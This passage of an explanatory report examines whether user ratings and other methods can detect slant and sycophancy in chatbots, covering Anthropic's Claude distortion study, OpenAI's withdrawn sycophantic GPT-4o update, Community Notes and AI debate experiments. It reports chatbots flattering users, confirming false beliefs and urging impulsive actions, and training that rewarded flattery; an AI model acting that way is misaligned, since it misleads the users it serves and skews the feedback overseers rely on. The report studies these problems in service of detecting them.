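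Claude might distort beliefs by confirming a user's suspicion that the government is watching them, or value judgments by calling the user's partner "toxic". It might distort actions by writing a personal message that the user sends unchanged. Severe cases were rare, according to Anthropic, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

The researchers then applied the same method to a separate set of 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Of these ratings, 79.8% were positive.

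| Type of conversation | Share of positive ratings, compared with 79.8% |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs | Higher |
| Moderate or severe potential to distort value judgments | Higher |
| Moderate or severe potential to distort actions | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| Signs that the user had made a value judgment at odds with their own values | Substantially lower |
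| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Substantially lower |

The last two rows show that users can give harmful advice low ratings once they recognise the harm. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". But the researchers could identify these cases largely because the users returned to the same conversation and said so. Someone who regrets a message a month later may never return to rate the advice.

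People who had adopted a false belief mostly still held it, so they saw no reason to complain. Signs of adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048% of the December conversations, compared with 0.018% for distorted actions. Ratings therefore missed the more common of the two harms.

Timing may partly explain the higher approval for potentially distorting conversations. Approval of all rated conversations rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. Potentially distorting conversations also became more common, especially after May 2025, so they came disproportionately from months when overall approval was higher. Approval from June 2025 onwards averaged about 83%. If all the potentially distorting conversations had come from those months, timing alone would put their approval about three points above the overall average. Sharma and colleagues found higher approval for these conversations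 across all topics, but they compared the ratings with an average for the whole period.

Potential for distortion also differs from slant. The two overlap a lot for beliefs, where the most common problem was that Claude flattered users by endorsing what they already thought. But the researchers also count handing over personal decisions as potential distortion, even when the user gets good advice, so some of the extra approval may have been deserved.

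The automated ratings add further uncertainty. In a check against human judgments, over 95% of Claude Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of the human's. But the scale has only four levels, so many "mild" cases could still have been rated "moderate", or the reverse, and the researchers drew their line between those two levels.

When rating is voluntary, people probably rate conversations that went very well or very badly more often than ordinary ones. Rating a conversation shares its full text with Anthropic, which may put off people who discussed something private. And nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more balanced answer, which they might have liked even better.

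A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers did somewhat better than the raw ratings. The researchers wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit distorting answers from Claude, generated 32 answers to each, and had the preference model select the best. Distorting answers were about as common among its selections as among all the answers, so the model neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged them.

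One of these conversations shows how debatable the labels can be. An overwhelmed user with a report due hadn't eaten by the afternoon and asked the AI to "just decide for me". One answer told the user to stop and eat immediately. Another gave much the same advice but added that the user knew their situation best, and asked what sounded more doable. The researchers had classed the first answer as distorting, but the preference model scored it at 0.838 and the second at −0.139, and many people would also prefer the first.

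### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, user ratings contributed to an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. For example, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.7, while the signal from user ratings scores them at 0.6 and 0.8. The honest answer scores higher if only the main signal counts. If user ratings make up more than a third of the total, the flattering answer scores higher, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

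OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory. User ratings probably made the problem worse, but OpenAI's account doesn't show that they would have caused it alone.

Ratings also helped the update pass its tests. The small group who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't specifically identify sycophancy. OpenAI's written specification discouraged sycophancy, yet none of the tests required for release measured it. The company gave its users' approval more weight than its experts' unease and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

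User feedback also helped to expose the problem. OpenAI monitored early use and internal signals, including feedback, for two days after the release. By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. Perhaps the wider release reached more people who disliked flattery, or let users compare their conversations in public. Written complaints may also have revealed problems that the average ratings had hidden.

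OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice people come to regret, but it may not help with false beliefs, since the Claude users who had adopted them still rated their conversations well. OpenAI later made a more useful promise to add tests for sycophancy and to block a release over concerns about the model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

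### Reports from government users

The US government has made user reports part of how it buys AI. A July 2025 executive order said that the language models agencies buy should be truthful and ideologically neutral. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a December memo from the White House budget office, explains how agencies should carry out the order.

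The memo gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to set up a process for employees to report answers that broke the two principles. Agencies must also ask sellers for a way to receive such feedback, though a general inbox is enough. A seller that refuses to correct an identified violation can lose its contract, but the memo doesn't specify how an agency should decide whether a report is right.

User ratings and complaints should work better for checking truthfulness than neutrality. If an employee reports a false date, the agency can check it. But when an employee complains that a summary of a tax bill is lopsided, the agency can rarely tell from one answer whether the summary is slanted or the employee simply disagrees with it. The order also forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments, and users can't tell from an answer what a developer intended.

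In autumn 2026 the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, issued a new contract clause for AI. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared from the clause. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models put accuracy and objectivity first. The clause also includes two measures that don't depend on an employee noticing slant in an answer: the government may run automated tests for bias, and contractors must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias.

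## Ways to learn about slant that do not depend on each user noticing it

An overseer can test for slant instead of waiting for users to notice it, and testing can require far fewer people. Judging by the experiment with sponsored books, a company would need about 1,140 users per version to detect hidden persuasion from their reports of bias, but about 180 to detect it from the books they chose. Other tests use panels of people with opposing views, slant that the testers have planted, matched questions from opposite political sides, later results, or a second adviser who argues against the first. Each would still miss some slant, and several would miss flattery.

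### Comparing versions at random

People who rarely notice slant can still reveal it as a group. Suppose a company randomly gives some users a slanted chatbot and others a fair one, and 14.6% of those with the slanted one complain, compared with 10% of the others. With about 800 people in each group, the company would have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, even though about 85% of the people with the slanted chatbot said nothing. The company can compare the complaint rates without judging which complaints are right.

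In practice it would need more people. If only one in twenty of these users sent in their complaint, it would need about 18,000 per version. If all of them did but only a tenth of the slanted version's conversations were slanted, it would need about 68,000.

Comparing complaints gives the wrong answer when users like the slant, as OpenAI's test group seemed to like the flattering GPT-4o update. The comparison also cannot detect slant that both versions share, such as slant from the same training data.

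Comparing what people choose can reveal slant even when they like it. In the book experiment, hidden persuasion raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 14 percentage points compared with neutral descriptions, but raised the share reporting bias by only 4, so a test based on reports needs about six times as many people. But the company has to know which choices to count. If it tracks only sales of sponsored books, it won't discover that the chatbot also favours a political party.

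### Panels with balanced views

Researchers can also recruit people from opposing parties to judge a chatbot's answers. Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer asked 24 language models from eight companies 30 political questions, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. More than 10,000 Americans then compared pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. Comparison works well with partisans because they can often agree on which of two texts leans further left even when they disagree about which is fair.

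Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning significantly towards Democratic views. The Democrats' judgment is stronger evidence, because partisans usually see bias against their own side. Simply telling the models to be neutral made their answers seem less left-leaning, especially to Republicans.

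A lean that members of both parties perceive is not necessarily slant, since the evidence may favour one side. The panel also judged answers to the researchers' questions, so it would miss a chatbot that told each user what they wanted to hear. Balancing the panel by party does not expose hidden advertising either, because a sponsored fund has no opposing party to object to it.

In 2019 the psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked nearly 2,000 Americans how much they trusted 60 news sites. When they gave Democrats and Republicans equal weight, the ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. Leaving out people who didn't know a site made the ratings much worse, probably because never having heard of a site is a good reason to distrust it, a clue that people don't have when they judge a famous chatbot.

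### The rule behind Community Notes

X, formerly Twitter, uses a stricter way of combining opposing views. In its Community Notes system, volunteers write notes correcting misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X publishes a note only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. The software has no information about anyone's politics, so it works out from past ratings who tends to disagree with whom. It places raters and notes on a line, with zero in the middle, and fits this equation:

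rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

If raters like a note because it suits their side, the last term accounts for their enthusiasm. The remainder is the note's helpfulness, which must reach 0.40. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) explains that the note's own position must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and that some further conditions apply.

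Suppose the baseline is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient, and each is at either +1 or −1 on the line. Four in five of the people who rate these two notes are at +1.

| | Average rating from people at +1 | Average rating from people at −1 | Average of all ratings | Helpfulness | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly useful note | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Partisan note | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.30 | No |

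The partisan note has the higher average only because most of the raters come from the side that likes it.

A chatbot company could treat complaints similarly, giving most weight to answers that people who usually disagree both call slanted. But usually only one person sees a chatbot's answer, whereas many people see the same post on X, so the company would have to show a sample of answers to a panel, with users' permission.

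Some evidence suggests that the rule improves on counting votes. X used a form of majority rule until 28 February 2022. In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026), ten independent evaluators judged 160 notes from before and after the change. The later notes scored higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Fewer notes received a verdict under the new rule.

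### Where agreement fails

Most Community Notes on X never get a verdict. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) found that 9.4% counted as helpful and 87.1% still needed more ratings. Laprevotte shows that this is partly because X's formula treats every note as if it began with about nine ratings of zero. After adjusting for the raters' leniency and positions, a note with ten real ratings must average 0.76 to count as helpful, while one with 100 needs only 0.44. Of the notes that failed only on helpfulness, a third had good enough ratings but too few. A rule like this would be slow to confirm slant on a subject that few people ask about.

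Agreement is also hardest to reach on the most divisive subjects. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found that around the 2024 American election, 6.9% of notes about the election reached helpful status, compared with 14.7% of all notes from the same weeks and 39% of notes about scams and impersonation. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta describes a false rumour that one candidate had received none of 24,000 votes. Volunteers wrote fifty notes to correct it, and none appeared. A chatbot's slanted answer about an election could go unflagged in the same way, because the side it favoured would not call it slanted.

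X's model also assumes that people disagree along a single dimension. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings in *Two Fault Lines* and found a second dimension, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second dimension, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. The researchers acknowledge that some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful.

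The opposite error is also possible. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* warns that in a society with several divisions, majority groups may agree on a misleading note at a minority's expense. People who disagree about taxes can share a prejudice, and the rule would then count that prejudice as consensus.

Volunteers are not typical users, either. According to *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026), a small and unusually polarised minority casts a disproportionate share of the ratings. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found in simulations that a small group of bad raters could stop helpful notes from appearing, and that X's algorithm suppressed many helpful notes even when every rater was honest. X partly addresses the reliance on volunteers by showing some notes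 to randomly chosen users and recording their ratings separately. A chatbot company could also choose its panel at random instead of relying on people keen to complain.

### Planting slant on purpose

Users' reports are easier to interpret if the company knows how often people call slanted and fair answers slanted. It can measure both by recruiting volunteers who agree to a test in which some of the answers are slanted, and telling them afterwards which ones. Suppose the volunteers call 50% of slanted answers and 15% of fair ones slanted. The company then asks a random sample of ordinary users, and 22% call their answer slanted. It can estimate the true share:

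share of answers that are slanted = (share called slanted − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that is (22 − 15) / (50 − 15), or 20%.

The estimate becomes unreliable when people are bad at detecting slant. With the rates from the book experiment, 14.6% for hidden persuasion and 10.7% for neutral descriptions, the formula gives 33% if 12% of users report slant. If the false-alarm rate were really 11.7% rather than 10.7%, it would give 10%.

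Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, ran something close to a test of deliberately slanted advice. In 448 sessions, people judged whether a claim about COVID-19 was true, questioned an AI adviser about it and judged it again. The researchers had told the adviser which answer to argue for, and that answer was wrong about half the time.

| | Adviser argued for the false answer | Adviser argued for the true answer |
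|---|---|---|
| People disagreed with the adviser's answer beforehand | 61% | 38% |
| People disagreed with it afterwards | 37% | 16% |

If we count disagreeing with the adviser as detecting a wrong answer, people had a hit rate of 37% and a false-alarm rate of 16% after talking to the adviser, which gives a d′ of 0.67. But their own opinions before the conversation already gave a d′ of 0.58, so talking to the adviser hardly improved their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It mostly made them more willing to accept whichever answer the adviser supported.

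A planted test measures only how well people detect the kinds of slant the testers thought of. Volunteers who know that some answers are slanted will probably also be more suspicious than ordinary users, so the company may overestimate both rates.

### Matched questions

Testers can check a chatbot for slant without relying on users by sending it the same request from opposite political sides. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests, ranging from persuasive essays to funny stories, on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. A model got a low score for even-handedness if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and only bullet points for the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

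OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, offering personal opinions, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI found little bias in answers to neutral or mildly slanted questions and moderate bias in answers to charged ones. Charged liberal questions had the strongest effect.

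OpenAI also estimated that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. But most responses have nothing to do with politics. If one in a hundred were about politics, up to 1% of those political responses could be biased.

The scores depend on the grader. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed about even-handedness in 92% of Anthropic's pairs, while human graders in a similar test agreed 85% of the time. But models can agree because they make the same mistakes. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. A grader with these weaknesses could penalise a fair answer and miss a far-right one.

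A chatbot that flattered everyone equally could also do well in Anthropic's test, since supporters of each side would get an equally enthusiastic answer. OpenAI's test should catch some of this flattery because it penalises amplifying the user's view. Anthropic's test also covered only single replies to short requests, so it would miss slant that develops over a long conversation. Comparing replies to requests from opposing political sides also does not expose slant towards an advertiser.

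### Who decides what is neutral?

OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote the standards for judging their own models. OpenAI based its grading instructions on its own specification for how ChatGPT should behave, and wrote sample answers to illustrate it. Anthropic acknowledges that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

Measurements of slant can depend on the standard the grader applies. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that its two graders, Claude and GPT-5, disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one of them said only that the issue was complex and that people had different views. Claude gave such pairs lower scores because that answer hadn't done what the user asked.

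Equal treatment can mislead. A chatbot that argues equally strongly for and against a false claim about a vaccine leaves the reader less well informed than one that argues mainly against it. Whoever sets the standard therefore has to decide which questions have two reasonable sides.

Hall argues in *AI's Political Architecture* that technology executives effectively make this decision until better measures exist. Governments have political interests too. Anthropic published its test while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI", as Fortune (2025) reported. A balanced panel takes the decision away from both executives and governments, but it makes current public opinion the standard, and the public can be wrong about facts. Publishing the questions and grading instructions, as Anthropic did, seems the best partial answer, because critics can then rerun the test with a different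 standard.

### Asking again later

Some slant becomes visible once the results of the advice are known. A company could ask users for a rating immediately and again three months later, when they know whether the repair worked or the landlord returned the deposit. If 60% of users who followed fair advice got a good result, compared with 45% of those who followed slanted advice, about 170 replies from each group would give the company an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

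The company should record what users thought at the start, because people who wrote with a slanted assistant misremembered their earlier opinions. It also needs replies from people who had no strong feelings about the result and from those who have stopped using the chatbot.

A lot of advice never produces a result that can be used to correct the chatbot. Someone who leaves a partner on a chatbot's advice can't find out how staying would have gone, and pension advice proves good or bad too late to help. People's later ratings also don't reveal false beliefs they still hold.

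### A second adviser who disagrees

One adviser can also make up for what another leaves out. In a debate, two AI advisers argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Rahman and colleagues found that people judged 63.2% of COVID-19 claims correctly before a debate and 70.1% afterwards. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

The newest experiments are in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026). They covered scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers recruited 507 people, choosing them so that about half began with a false belief about the subject. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides.

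| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, with a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but people in that group started lower and had more room to improve. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had only about 90 people and the single-adviser group about 80, so the gap between 57.6% and 48.8% could be due to chance. In a separate part of the study, discussing the debate in groups did not make people more accurate.

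These experiments make a single adviser look worse than most real ones, because the researchers had it argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) drops this requirement to make the comparison fairer. Someone whose adviser is right nine times in ten would do better following it than judging a debate with 58% or even 70% accuracy. But when listeners can't tell whether their adviser is slanted, their situation is closer to the one in the experiments.

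Debate may help because an opponent has a reason to mention what the other adviser left out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in earlier experiments with a single human adviser, many people erred because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent may also become more necessary as models improve. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports an experiment where people judging the answers agreed more often with stronger AI advisers and so became less accurate.

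A second adviser could tell someone who is angry with a flatmate the flatmate's side, which flattering chatbots rarely mention. But the second adviser can only supply facts it knows. Carro and colleagues used the same model for both sides, and two copies of a model that never learned about a drug's side effect would both omit it.

Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI would make debate practical for many more answers, but the results are mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall was not statistically significant.
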